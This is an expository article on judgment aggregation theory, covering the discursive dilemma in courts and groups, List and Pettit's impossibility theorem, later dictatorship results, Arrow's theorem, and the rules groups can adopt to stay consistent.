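# Judgment aggregation: List and Pettit's theory and its use in AI alignment

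## How consistent people can form an inconsistent group

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on logically connected propositions into a single set of judgments. Courts with several judges face this task, as do promotion committees, company boards and governments that have to follow a party programme. The philosophers List and Pettit gave the subject its present form in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), which set out a formal model and proved that no rule meeting a few modest conditions always gives a complete and consistent result. Economists, lawyers, political scientists and computer scientists have since extended the theory. Since 2024, some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want, have argued that theories of group choice should guide their work.

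### A court and a workplace

A plaintiff claims that a defendant broke a contract. By law the defendant is liable if and only if a valid contract was in place and the defendant's conduct breached it. Three judges hear the case and come to these views:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

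Each judge applies the law correctly to his or her beliefs. Under the conclusion-based rule, the court votes only on liability. Two of the three judges reject it, so the defendant is not liable. Under the premise-based rule, the court votes on the two premises, contract and breach, and then applies the law to the results. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the defendant is liable. The two rules give opposite verdicts even though both use simple majorities and the judges' beliefs are the same.

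Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, gave an example of the problem outside the courtroom. The employees of a company they own must decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. Pettit gave them two questions to consider, and List and Pettit later added a third, which makes the outcome starker. An employee will support the sacrifice only if he or she thinks the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

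| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Pay sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three employees oppose the sacrifice, but each premise in its favor has the support of two of them. A vote on the premises would therefore commit the group to a policy that no member wants.

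The group can be inconsistent because different people make up the majority for each premise. In the court, Judges 1 and 3 find that there was a valid contract, and Judges 2 and 3 find that there was a breach. A person who reasons correctly accepts the conclusion only if they accept every premise, so only people who belong to every majority support the conclusion. In the court that is only Judge 3, and in the workplace it is no one.

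Premises joined by "or" cause the same problem in reverse. Pettit borrows a case in which a court must order a retrial if the earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and a third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground.

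### The terms of the theory

A *judgment*, in this literature, is a yes-or-no verdict on a proposition. The *agenda* is the set of propositions the group has to judge, along with their negations. A member's *judgment set* contains the propositions on the agenda that he or she accepts, and a *profile* lists every member's judgment set. The three judges' rows in the court table make up a profile. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns each admissible profile into one collective set of judgments. The most familiar example is majority voting on every proposition.

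List and Pettit assume that every member's judgment set meets three conditions, and they ask whether the group's set can meet them as well:

- *Completeness*: for every proposition on the agenda, the set contains either the proposition or its negation.
- *Consistency*: the set never contains both a proposition and its negation.
- *Deductive closure*: if the propositions in the set logically entail another proposition on the agenda, the set contains that one too.

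This definition of consistency is weak. Someone could accept "P", "if P then Q" and "not Q" without violating it, because none of the three is the direct negation of another, even though they cannot all be true. Deductive closure rules this out. "P" and "if P then Q" entail "Q", so the set must also contain "Q", which contradicts "not Q". Together, the two conditions amount to consistency in the ordinary logical sense, where everything in the set can be true at once. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009), a review of the field, uses that ordinary sense from the start.

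Majority voting can violate one of these conditions. Take an agenda of P, Q, "P and Q", and their negations. One member accepts P and Q and therefore their conjunction, another accepts P but rejects Q, and a third accepts Q but rejects P. Majorities then accept P, Q, and "not (P and Q)". This set is complete and consistent in the weak sense, but it is not deductively closed, since it lacks "P and Q". If the group adds what follows from its judgments, it accepts both "P and Q" and its negation.

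List and Pettit distinguish judgments from degrees of belief. A judge may be 60 or 90 per cent confident that a contract was valid, but a judgment does not come in degrees. Someone who judges that the contract was *probably* valid still accepts a proposition outright, in this case a proposition about probability.

They also distinguish judgments from preferences, which are rankings of options such as candidates or restaurants. In their account, preference aggregation treats each issue as independent and looks for a collective ranking of the alternatives within it, whereas judgment aggregation deals with issues that bear on one another. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, blurs this distinction by pointing out that preferring one thing to another means judging it preferable, which makes preference a special case of judgment. In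 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet found that majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x even when every voter has a coherent ranking. He called the propositions the majority chose an "inconsistent system", and Mongin reads this voting paradox as having been a problem of logical coherence from the start.

### From the doctrinal paradox to the discursive dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces problems of the same structure to the mathematician Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. The modern discussion began with the American legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who published work in 1986 on how courts with several judges reach decisions. Kornhauser introduced the name "doctrinal paradox" in 1992, and he and Sager presented the contract case in a 1993 article. They found it paradoxical that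 a court that decides case by case, voting on the outcome, can contradict a court that decides issue by issue, voting on the points that legal doctrine makes relevant.

Pettit renamed the problem the "discursive dilemma." It is "discursive" because it can arise in any group that tries to base its judgments on reasons, even without a legal doctrine. It is a "dilemma," rather than a paradox in the strict sense, because the group has to choose between options that each have a drawback. The votes can also take place at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When they vote in September on cuts elsewhere in the budget, their earlier decisions limit what they can coherently say.

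Many writers use "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" interchangeably. Mongin objects because the move from the first to the second changed the problem. The doctrinal paradox requires premises, a conclusion and two procedures whose results differ. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction within the set of judgments that the majority accepts, and it requires no division into premises and conclusions. List and Pettit treat the legal rule as one more proposition for the judges to vote on. All three judges accept "liable if and only if there was a valid contract and a breach". Majorities also accept that there was a valid contract, accept that there was a breach and reject liability, and those four judgments cannot all be correct. LSE's *Judgment aggregation*, an online bibliography that List compiled, describes the same shift from earlier accounts that held the legal rule fixed to later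 ones that put it to the vote.

The broader version also covers cases where no outside doctrine links the questions and the members disagree about the link itself, as in an example from List's review. The members of a government consider whether the country can afford a budget deficit, whether it should spend more on health care if it can afford a deficit, and whether it should spend more on health care. A third of them say yes to all three. Another third think a deficit is affordable but deny that higher health spending should follow, and they oppose the spending. The rest agree that it should follow if a deficit is affordable, but they think a deficit is unaffordable and also oppose the spending. Two thirds therefore accept that a deficit is affordable, two thirds accept that the country should spend more on health care if it can afford a deficit, and two thirds reject more health spending.

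Mongin grants that this reformulation made a general theory possible, but thinks it lost the distinction between the issues and the case, which gives a judicial decision its structure. He also argues that legal doctrine may be a rule or a command, and that it would then be odd for judges to vote on whether it is true by the same procedure they use for the facts. The objection is a good one for courts, since judges are supposed to apply the doctrine. It matters less for a government or a workforce that has to work out its own reasons, and the impossibility theorem grew out of the general form of the dilemma.

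### How often the majority contradicts itself

Majority voting by consistent people gives consistent results when the group faces one question, or several questions with no logical connection. List shows that the results can be inconsistent exactly when the agenda contains a set of three or more propositions that cannot all be true together but become consistent if any one of them is removed. P, Q and "not (P and Q)" form such a set. If each of three members rejects a different one of these propositions and accepts the other two, every member is consistent, but each proposition has two supporters out of three, so the majority accepts all three.

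The probability of a group inconsistency depends on how opinions are spread. In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) calculated this probability for a conclusion that holds if and only if P and Q both hold. A consistent member then has one of four combinations of views: both P and Q, P only, Q only, or neither. Suppose that each combination is equally likely for each member, and that members form their views independently. Social choice theorists call this assumption an "impartial culture".

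With three members there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely profiles. The majority is inconsistent when at least two members accept P, at least two accept Q, and fewer than two accept both. That takes at least four acceptances from three people, so somebody must accept both. Only one person can do so, because two would give the conclusion a majority as well. The other two must supply one more vote for P and one more for Q, so one accepts only P and the other only Q, as in the court case. Three people can fill these three roles in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so the majority is inconsistent in 6 of the 64 profiles, or about 9 per cent.

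For a larger group, take an odd number of members so that there are no ties. If the four combinations are equally likely, a member's view on P works like the toss of a fair coin, and the view on Q like a separate toss. A majority accepts P with probability one half and accepts Q with probability one half, independently, so majorities accept both premises a quarter of the time. The group is inconsistent in all of those cases except the ones where more than half the members accept P and Q together:

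chance of inconsistency = 1/4 − chance that more than half the members accept both P and Q

With three members, the term to subtract is 10/64, which leaves the same 6/64 as before. As the group grows, the share of members who accept both premises approaches a quarter, and the chance that it exceeds a half falls towards zero. The chance of inconsistency therefore rises towards 25 per cent, reaching 21.6 per cent with 11 members and 24.9 per cent with 31.

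These figures describe a perfectly even spread of opinion, and they do not survive small departures from it. List's calculations include the following cases:

| Chance of each view, in per cent (both / P only / Q only / neither) | 3 members | 101 members | 1,501 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 26 / 25 / 25 / 24 | 9.8% | 33.6% | 61.0% |
| 24 / 27 / 25 / 24 | 9.7% | 23.8% | 16.8% |
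| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 | 21.6% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 | 13.2% | 15.6% | 0.01% |

The 25 per cent chance of inconsistency depends on an even spread, which puts expected support for each premise at exactly one half, so it does not estimate how often real groups contradict themselves. In a large group, a small change in the spread alters the chance greatly. If one percentage point moves from "neither" to "both", expected support for P and for Q rises to 51 per cent, while only 26 per cent are likely to accept the two together. A large enough group is then almost certain to be inconsistent. If expected support for either premise instead falls to 49 per cent, as it does for Q in the third row, the chance approaches zero as the group grows.

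The assumption that a member's views on P and Q are independent matters just as much. If the same people accept P and Q, the two majorities are identical and no inconsistency can arise. List also considers members who are trying to get the facts right and who judge each premise correctly more often than not. When both premises are true and each member's accuracy on each lies between 50 and about 71 per cent (the square root of one half), fewer than half the members can be expected to get both right, and a large group is almost sure to be inconsistent. Above 71 per cent, inconsistency becomes unlikely. This threshold rises to about 79 per cent with three premises and 93 per cent with ten. If at least one premise is false, a large group of such members will almost always reject it and stay consistent.

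List concludes that the paradox is likely under plausible conditions, and repeats this in the published version, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005). This conclusion rests more on models than on observed votes. Liu and Xia (2022), in *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes*, note that many researchers have criticised the impartial culture assumption as unrealistic, and that data are scarce because courts and similar bodies decide rarely and often in private. Their own model lets members' underlying opinions depend on one another in any way and adds independent noise to each. The chance of a paradox in this model depends on the logical link, the voting thresholds and the opinions the model allows. It may be zero, may approach zero as the group grows, or may stay above some fixed level however large the group becomes.

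A 1990 referendum in California provides evidence from a real electorate. Voters passed two of three related environmental propositions and rejected the third. List cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker in which fewer than 6 per cent of the sampled voters had chosen that combination themselves. Voters did not vote on the combination as a whole, but if they had, they would presumably have rejected it.

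## Why no even-handed rule removes the problem

Instead of using majority voting, a group could require two thirds of its members, or all of them, to agree before it accepts a proposition. A high enough threshold keeps the group consistent, but it can leave questions on the agenda unanswered. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no threshold always makes the group's judgments complete, consistent and deductively closed. Their theorem covers every rule that treats members alike and propositions alike, even when the agenda contains only P, Q, "P and Q", and their negations.

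### The 2002 theorem

The theorem places three conditions on an aggregation rule:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible profile in which each member's judgment set is complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if members swap judgment sets with one another.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

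In a group of two or more people, no rule that meets these conditions always yields a collective judgment set that is complete, consistent and deductively closed.

The case for universal domain is that a group cannot choose its members' opinions in advance, so a rule that works only for convenient profiles is unsatisfactory. The condition covers only perfectly rational members, though few real people are perfectly rational. This restriction strengthens the theorem, because a rule that fails for perfectly rational members still fails if the group also admits less coherent members.

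Under anonymity, a rule can take into account the size of a majority but not who is in it. This suits judges and voters, who have equal standing, better than it suits a panel with a single specialist.

Systematicity combines independence and neutrality. Independence means that the verdict on a proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition. Neutrality requires the same standard for all propositions, so if two thirds is enough to accept one, it is enough to accept any other. List and Pettit defend systematicity as even-handed treatment of propositions but concede that it is demanding. Many familiar rules meet all three conditions, including majority voting, supermajority voting and unanimity, and so does the strange rule of accepting whatever a minority supports.

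### The proof

Suppose a rule meets all three conditions and always gives a complete, consistent and deductively closed result. Under systematicity, the verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and under anonymity only their number counts. Two propositions with the same number of supporters must therefore receive the same verdict. A single profile in which this is impossible is enough to refute the rule.

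If half the members of a group accept P and the other half accept not-P, an even-handed rule has to accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

This may look like an ordinary tie, but odd-sized groups, which cannot tie, fare no better. Let *n* be an odd number, three or more, and divide the members as follows:

| Number of members | P | Q | P and Q | not-(P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
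| (n − 1)/2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| (n − 3)/2 | no | no | no | yes |
| Total supporters | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 | (n − 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |

With three members, this is the court case. With five, two members accept both propositions, one accepts only P, one accepts only Q and one accepts neither.

P, Q and "not-(P and Q)" have equally many supporters, so the rule accepts all three or none. If it accepts all three, deductive closure adds "P and Q", so the group accepts both "P and Q" and its negation. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it rejected the negation. Deductive closure then requires it to accept P, which it also rejected. Both options fail, so no such rule exists.

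The argument assumes no particular threshold, so it applies to all of them. If (n + 1)/2 votes are enough, the group accepts too many propositions, and if they are not, it accepts too few. List notes that the theorem also holds if the agenda contains "P or Q" or "if P then Q" instead of "P and Q".

### Without anonymity, a dictator

A group might try to avoid the problem by dropping anonymity and giving some members more weight, such as extra votes for its chair. Pauly and van Hees (2006) showed in *Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation* that the only rules satisfying the remaining conditions are dictatorships, under which the group always adopts the judgment set of one fixed member.

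List sketches an argument for more general agendas, and a short version of it proves the point for the agenda of P, Q and "P and Q". A set of members is *winning* for a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever exactly those members accept it. Under systematicity, the same sets are winning for every proposition.

1. Either a given set wins or the set of all other members wins, but never both. To see this, let the first set accept P and everyone else accept not-P. The group must accept exactly one of the two.
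2. If sets A and B both win, so does their overlap. Let exactly the members of A accept P, and exactly the members of B accept Q. The group accepts P and Q, so it must accept "P and Q", whose only supporters are the people in both sets.
3. The empty set does not win. If it did, the whole membership would lose, by step 1. Then if everyone accepted P and nobody accepted Q, the group would accept "P and Q" but not P.
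4. Now take the overlap of all the winning sets. It wins, by step 2, so it contains at least one person, by step 3. No set without that person wins, so every set with that person does, by step 1. The group therefore accepts exactly what that person accepts.

Step 2 is the discursive dilemma again. In the court, two winning majorities had only one judge in common, and one judge is not a majority. A systematic rule avoids the dilemma only if the members shared by any two winning sets also form a winning set, which means that at least one person must belong to every winning set.

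### How much logic the agenda needs

Later theorems established which agendas cause the problem. In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) showed that an agenda causes it if it has two features. First, the agenda contains a *minimal inconsistent set* of three or more propositions, which clash as a group but become consistent if any one is removed. Such a set lets majority voting contradict itself. Second, the agenda contains a minimal inconsistent set that can be made consistent by negating an even number of its members. The court's agenda has both features, because "valid contract", "breach" and "not liable" clash, and negating the first two removes the clash.

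On such agendas, the only rules that satisfy universal domain, systematicity and collective rationality are dictatorships and *inverse dictatorships*, in which the group always accepts the opposite of what one fixed member accepts. An inverse dictatorship is possible only if reversing every judgment in a consistent set always gives another consistent set. Reversing a ranking always gives another ranking, but reversing a consistent set of judgments on the court's agenda can give an inconsistent one.

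An example shows why the even-number requirement matters. On the agenda of P, Q, "P if and only if Q", and their negations, a group with an odd number of members could accept a proposition exactly when an odd number of them accept it. With three members, one or three votes would carry a proposition and two would defeat it. This rule meets all the conditions of the 2002 theorem and never produces a contradiction on this agenda. It is also absurd, because an extra vote for P can defeat P. List reports a theorem by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe that excludes such rules by adding *monotonicity*, which requires an accepted proposition to stay accepted if one more member comes to support it. With this condition added, dictatorships are the only rules left for every agenda where majority voting can produce a contradiction.

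If systematicity is weakened to independence, the group can set different thresholds for different propositions. The court could accept each of "valid contract", "breach" and "liable" only when all its judges do, and accept the negation otherwise. All the judges find the defendant liable exactly when all of them find both a contract and a breach, so the court never contradicts itself. The rule is anonymous and independent, but it is not neutral, because the court needs every judge's vote to accept "valid contract" and only one to accept "no valid contract".

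List and Pettit left open in a note whether the impossibility would survive if a rule had to treat alike only propositions of the same logical form. It does not survive on the agenda of P, Q and "P and Q", because the court's unanimity rule in this example treats P and Q alike.

This escape also fails on richer agendas. One proposition *conditionally entails* another if the first, together with other propositions on the agenda, entails the second. Those other propositions must be compatible with the first and, separately, with the negation of the second. An agenda is *totally blocked* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other. The court's agenda is not totally blocked, because no chain from "no valid contract" leads to a positive proposition.

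Such chains matter if the group must also accept whatever all its members accept, a condition called *unanimity preservation*. Suppose a set of members wins for one proposition, and that proposition conditionally entails another. If everyone accepts the helpers and exactly the members of that set accept the two propositions, the group accepts the first proposition and, by unanimity, the helpers. It must then accept the second proposition, so the same set wins for both. If chains connect the whole agenda, the same sets win for every proposition. Independence then implies systematicity, so the rule must again be a dictatorship.

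Dietrich and List proved this for agendas that are totally blocked and also meet the even-number requirement. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, proved it independently, along with the converse: for groups of at least three, every other finite agenda allows some non-dictatorial rule. Here is how the main theorems compare, all of them assuming universal domain and collective rationality:

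| Theorem | Further conditions | Agenda | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit | systematicity, anonymity | P, Q, "P and Q" | none |
| Pauly and van Hees | systematicity | the same | dictatorships |
| Dietrich and List | systematicity | minimal inconsistent set of three or more; even-number requirement | dictatorships and inverse dictatorships |
| Dokow and Holzman | independence, unanimity preservation | totally blocked; even-number requirement | dictatorships |

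*Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) extends Dokow and Holzman's work to rules that need not preserve unanimity. The main results also have computer-checked proofs in the language Lean.

### Arrow's theorem as a special case

The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved a similar result for preference aggregation in 1951. It applies to a group that must rank three or more options, using a rule that turns every possible combination of individual rankings into a collective ranking. Arrow required that the group prefer x to y whenever every member does, and that its ranking of x and y depend only on how members rank those two. He showed that only a dictatorship can meet both conditions.

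In a follow-up paper of 2004, List and Pettit connected the two problems by rewriting rankings as judgments. Someone who ranks x first, y second and z third accepts "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "x is better than z". The rules of ranking supply the logic: the last of these judgments follows from the other two. Condorcet's voting paradox then looks like this:

| | x better than y? | y better than z? | x better than z? |
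|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 (x, y, z) | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 (y, z, x) | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 (z, x, y) | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

As in the court example, the majority accepts two propositions and rejects what follows from them, so a majority cycle is an inconsistent judgment set.

List and Pettit did not obtain Arrow's theorem itself this way. Their version for rankings assumes anonymity and neutrality, which are stronger than Arrow's conditions, though it does not require the group to respect unanimous preferences. Dietrich and List showed that the agenda of rankings over three or more options is totally blocked and meets the even-number requirement. For example, "x is better than y" can be linked to its opposite in three steps. Together with "y is better than z", it implies "x is better than z". Together with "y is better than x", that implies "y is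 better than z". Together with "z is better than x", that in turn implies "y is better than x". Arrow's conditions match independence and unanimity preservation exactly, so his theorem for rankings without ties follows from Dietrich and List's. If ties are allowed, the translation gives a slightly weaker result than Arrow's.

Translating in the other direction, from judgments to preferences, is harder. One could treat each whole judgment set as an option and ask members to rank these options, but a member's judgment set reveals only their first choice. List and Pettit show that the missing information matters. In the court case, suppose the judge who found only a contract and the judge who found both a contract and a breach each rank "breach only" second, the remaining judge ranks it first, and everyone ranks "neither" last. "Breach only" then beats every other combination in head-to-head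 majority votes, so the preferences yield a clear winner even though the judgments produce a discursive dilemma.

### Estimates as well as verdicts

Groups often have to settle on numbers rather than yes-or-no answers. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extended the impossibility to questions with many possible values. In their example, three experts forecast a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two:

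| | Productivity (euros per worker) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's productivity and employment estimates multiply to that expert's GDP forecast, but this doesn't hold for the panel's medians or averages. Multiplying the median productivity and employment estimates gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, 144 billion below the median GDP forecast. Multiplying the averages gives 3,090 billion, about 74 billion above the average forecast. The medians are inconsistent because Expert 3 has the middle estimate for both productivity and employment but the lowest for GDP.

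Their Theorem 1 applies whenever values for three or more questions can clash even though any smaller selection of them is compatible. Here, 106,000 euros, 26 million workers and 2,900 billion euros clash, but any two of those figures could be correct together. The theorem also covers disagreement about the connection itself, because the formula linking the quantities can be one of the questions. In all such cases no rule meets the following six conditions:

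- *Universality*: the rule accepts every profile of consistent estimates.
- *Collective rationality*: the group's estimates are consistent with one another.
- *Anonymity*: members count equally.
- *Pairwise neutrality*: if the group splits into two camps, each behind one full set of estimates, and one camp prevails, it would also prevail if the camps exchanged sets.
- *Issuewise independence*: the group's value for each question depends only on members' values for that question.
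- *Reinforcement monotonicity*: the result does not change if a member switches to the group's own set of estimates.

The median meets every condition except collective rationality. Averaging violates both collective rationality and reinforcement monotonicity. For example, if half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, but it rises above 15 if someone switches from 10 to 15. Adopting the full set of estimates that most members submit keeps the group consistent but violates independence.

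Dietrich and List consider the first four conditions hard to give up and the last two more open to dispute. Independence requires the panel to settle its GDP figure without considering what its members think about productivity and employment, even though GDP is the product of the two. They still want independence and reinforcement monotonicity because a rule without them gives members opportunities to gain by misreporting their views.

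## Which condition to give up, and at what cost

A group that wants its judgments to be coherent whatever its members think has to relax at least one condition of the 2002 theorem. List and Pettit describe six ways to do this, one for each condition on the rule and one for each part of collective rationality, but they regard only four as workable. The contract case is a good test of these options because different options lead the court to different verdicts. Judge 1 finds a contract but no breach, Judge 2 finds a breach but no contract, and Judge 3 finds both and is the only one to hold the defendant liable.

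### Narrowing the range of opinion, or naming an authority

Majority voting produces consistent judgments if the members' disagreements follow certain patterns. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, called one of these patterns *unidimensional alignment*. A profile is unidimensionally aligned if the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The order must be the same for every proposition, but the supporters may be on the left for one and on the right for another.

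In a group with an odd number of members, the majority then agrees on every question with the median member, who stands in the middle of the line. The supporters of any majority view fill more than half the line from one end, so they include the median member. The group's judgments are therefore as consistent as that member's. If the group has an even number of members, it accepts whatever the middle two agree on and leaves open only the questions on which the vote is tied. List also proved that, on aligned profiles, majority voting is the only anonymous and systematic rule that gives coherent judgments and leaves only ties undecided.

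The three judges cannot form such a line. Judge 1 alone denies the breach, Judge 2 alone denies the contract, and Judge 3 alone accepts liability. Each would therefore have to stand at an end, and a line has only two. If Judge 2 also denied the breach, the order 3, 1, 2 would work, and the court would adopt Judge 1's views that there was a contract but no breach and no liability.

Some theorists of deliberative democracy hope that discussion will produce this kind of order. This is a more modest hope than consensus, since members can still disagree as long as they do so along one dimension. List and Pettit mention the idea but cite Cass Sunstein's work on group polarization as a reason to doubt it. Even if discussion often helps, a court cannot turn a case away because its judges disagree along more than one dimension.

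Dropping anonymity is simpler. If the court always adopts one judge's views, it is always coherent, but the defendant is liable if that judge is Judge 3 and not liable if it is either of the others. List and Pettit think a more realistic option is a limited authority who steps in only when the votes conflict and whose decisions members can appeal. They see something like this in companies, where directors keep the firm's position coherent and shareholders can revolt. But the votes conflict in the contract case, so the presiding judge would decide the outcome alone.

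### Leaving questions open

A group can also give up completeness and accept only what a large majority supports. With *k* questions to settle, a threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. For three questions, that means more than two thirds. If three propositions pass, fewer than a third of the members reject each one, so the members who reject at least one can't make up the whole group. Somebody therefore accepts all three, and since that person is consistent, the three can be true together.

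If the judges take the law as given, the court has three questions to decide: contract, breach and liability. A threshold of more than two thirds requires all three judges to agree. They aren't unanimous on any question, so the court leaves all three undecided.

If the threshold is below unanimity, a group using this method can also accept propositions without accepting what follows from them. Suppose that four members of a group of ten accept both P and Q, three accept only P and three accept only Q. P and Q each have seven votes, which is enough for the group to accept them, but "P and Q" has only four. The group can add the conjunction as a logical consequence, but it then accepts a proposition that most members reject and violates systematicity.

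List and Pettit mainly worry about paralysis, because a group that acts only when nearly everyone agrees will seldom act. A court could avoid this by treating an open question as a failure by the plaintiff to prove the claim, but "liable" would then be harder to establish than "not liable", so the court would no longer treat propositions equally. Allowing incomplete judgments also doesn't guarantee that power is widely shared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if such a group keeps independence and respects unanimous views, some fixed subset of members decides the outcome. Under the unanimity rule that subset is everyone, but under other rules it can be smaller.

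The conclusion-based rule is more selectively incomplete, since it leaves only the premises undecided. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List connects this rule with a "minimal liberal" view of politics, on which a group should decide what to do and leave the reasons to its members. For example, legislators may all want to protect a natural habitat, some for its beauty and others for its biodiversity or the tourism it brings. If they also declared that they were protecting God's creation, they could lose the support of atheists who would otherwise have voted for protection.

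### Whether a group has to be rational

The remaining option is to let the group's judgments be incoherent. The court would find a contract and a breach but reject liability. It would then either draw no conclusion from these findings or accept the contradiction that follows. List and Pettit reject both because they do not see how such judgments could guide action.

Sugden (2012) raised the question behind that verdict in *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, a critical notice of List and Pettit's book *Group Agency*. The book puts judgment aggregation at the centre of its account of groups as agents. One can grant that a person needs coherent beliefs and still doubt that a group does. Officials can carry out an order dismissing the claim against the defendant, whatever the judges said about the contract. Institutions may also work well through habits and procedures that nobody designed to express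 a single point of view.

The case for coherence, as List and Pettit point out, is that a party, a church or a public board must justify its decisions to its members and to outsiders, and it cannot do so with principles that imply the opposite decision. List distinguishes the demand that a group be able to give reasons for its decisions, which he calls conversability, from the demand that its decisions fit together across issues and over time, which he calls integrity.

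How much an inconsistency matters depends on how the judgments are used afterwards. Later courts will rely on a ruling about what counts as a breach, and voters will rely on a party's programme, so a contradiction in either does damage. A contradiction does less harm to a committee that meets once and dissolves, but even that committee gains little from it, because the conclusion-based rule would give the same decision without the contradiction. The doubts about group rationality are therefore a better argument for leaving reasons unsettled than for asserting inconsistent ones.

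### Giving some propositions priority

Most of the rules that theorists recommend give up systematicity. One family takes the questions in a fixed order, puts each to a majority vote, and skips the vote if earlier answers already settle the matter. In the court, the order decides the outcome:

| Order of questions | Contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liable | yes | yes | yes (derived) |
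| Liable, contract, breach | yes | no (derived) | no |
| Liable, breach, contract | no (derived) | yes | no |

The first row is the premise-based rule. The order of votes also matters for List and Pettit's political party, which votes on tax cuts in January, on defence in June and on other spending in September. Suppose it must balance its budget and its members split as the judges do. Voting in that order commits it to cuts in other spending that most members oppose. If it had voted on those cuts first, it would have rejected them and could have kept only one of its two promises on tax and defence. Whoever sets the order therefore has a good deal of power, although a party can revise its January decision in September, which a strict sequential rule doesn't allow.

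The premise-based rule avoids this arbitrariness if everyone agrees on which propositions are the premises. In a court, legal doctrine settles this. List and Pettit note that elsewhere, one person may reason from P and Q to a conclusion, while another is surer that the conclusion is false and infers that P or Q is false. There is no logical reason to prefer either starting point.

The premise-based rule can also override a unanimous group, as it did in the workplace vote on the pay sacrifice. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) gives an example with "or" that can be applied to the habitat case. If each of three legislators accepts a different one of three sufficient reasons for protecting the habitat, every reason loses by two votes to one, and the rule rejects the protection that all three want.

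*Distance-based rules* need no premises. They consider every judgment set that the law allows and choose the one that disagrees least with the members. The usual measure counts the propositions on which two judgment sets differ, which computer scientists call the Hamming distance, and adds up the counts for all the members. For the court it gives:

| Possible group view | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
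|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Contract, no breach, not liable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| No contract, breach, not liable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No contract, no breach, not liable | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The majority view, that there was a contract and a breach but no liability, would score only 3, but it is inconsistent with the law. The three judges' positions therefore tie, and these are also the three results that the different voting orders produced. To break the tie, the court would have to favour a particular judge or outcome.

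According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins object that the measure counts some disagreements twice. Judges 1 and 3 differ on liability only because they differ on the breach, yet the distance between them is 2. Duddy and Piggins propose counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one judgment set into another. On that measure Judge 3 is one step from each colleague, while Judges 1 and 2 are two steps apart. Judge 3's position then has a total distance of 2, against 3 for each of the others, so the defendant is liable. The verdict therefore depends on a technical choice of distance measure, and the parties could reasonably ask why that choice should decide their case.

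### Voting against one's own beliefs

Rules that connect the questions give members a reason to misreport their views. Judge 1 believes that the defendant is not liable because there was no breach, but if all the judges vote honestly, the premise-based rule makes the defendant liable. Judge 1 can prevent this by voting against the contract premise despite believing it. Only Judge 3 then supports that premise, so it fails and the defendant is not liable.

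Voting dishonestly helps only a judge who cares mainly about the verdict. Judge 1 disagrees with the group's result on breach and liability if he votes honestly, and on contract and breach if he doesn't, which is two issues either way. The conclusion-based rule removes the temptation to vote dishonestly, because a judge who wants the defendant cleared can just vote "not liable".

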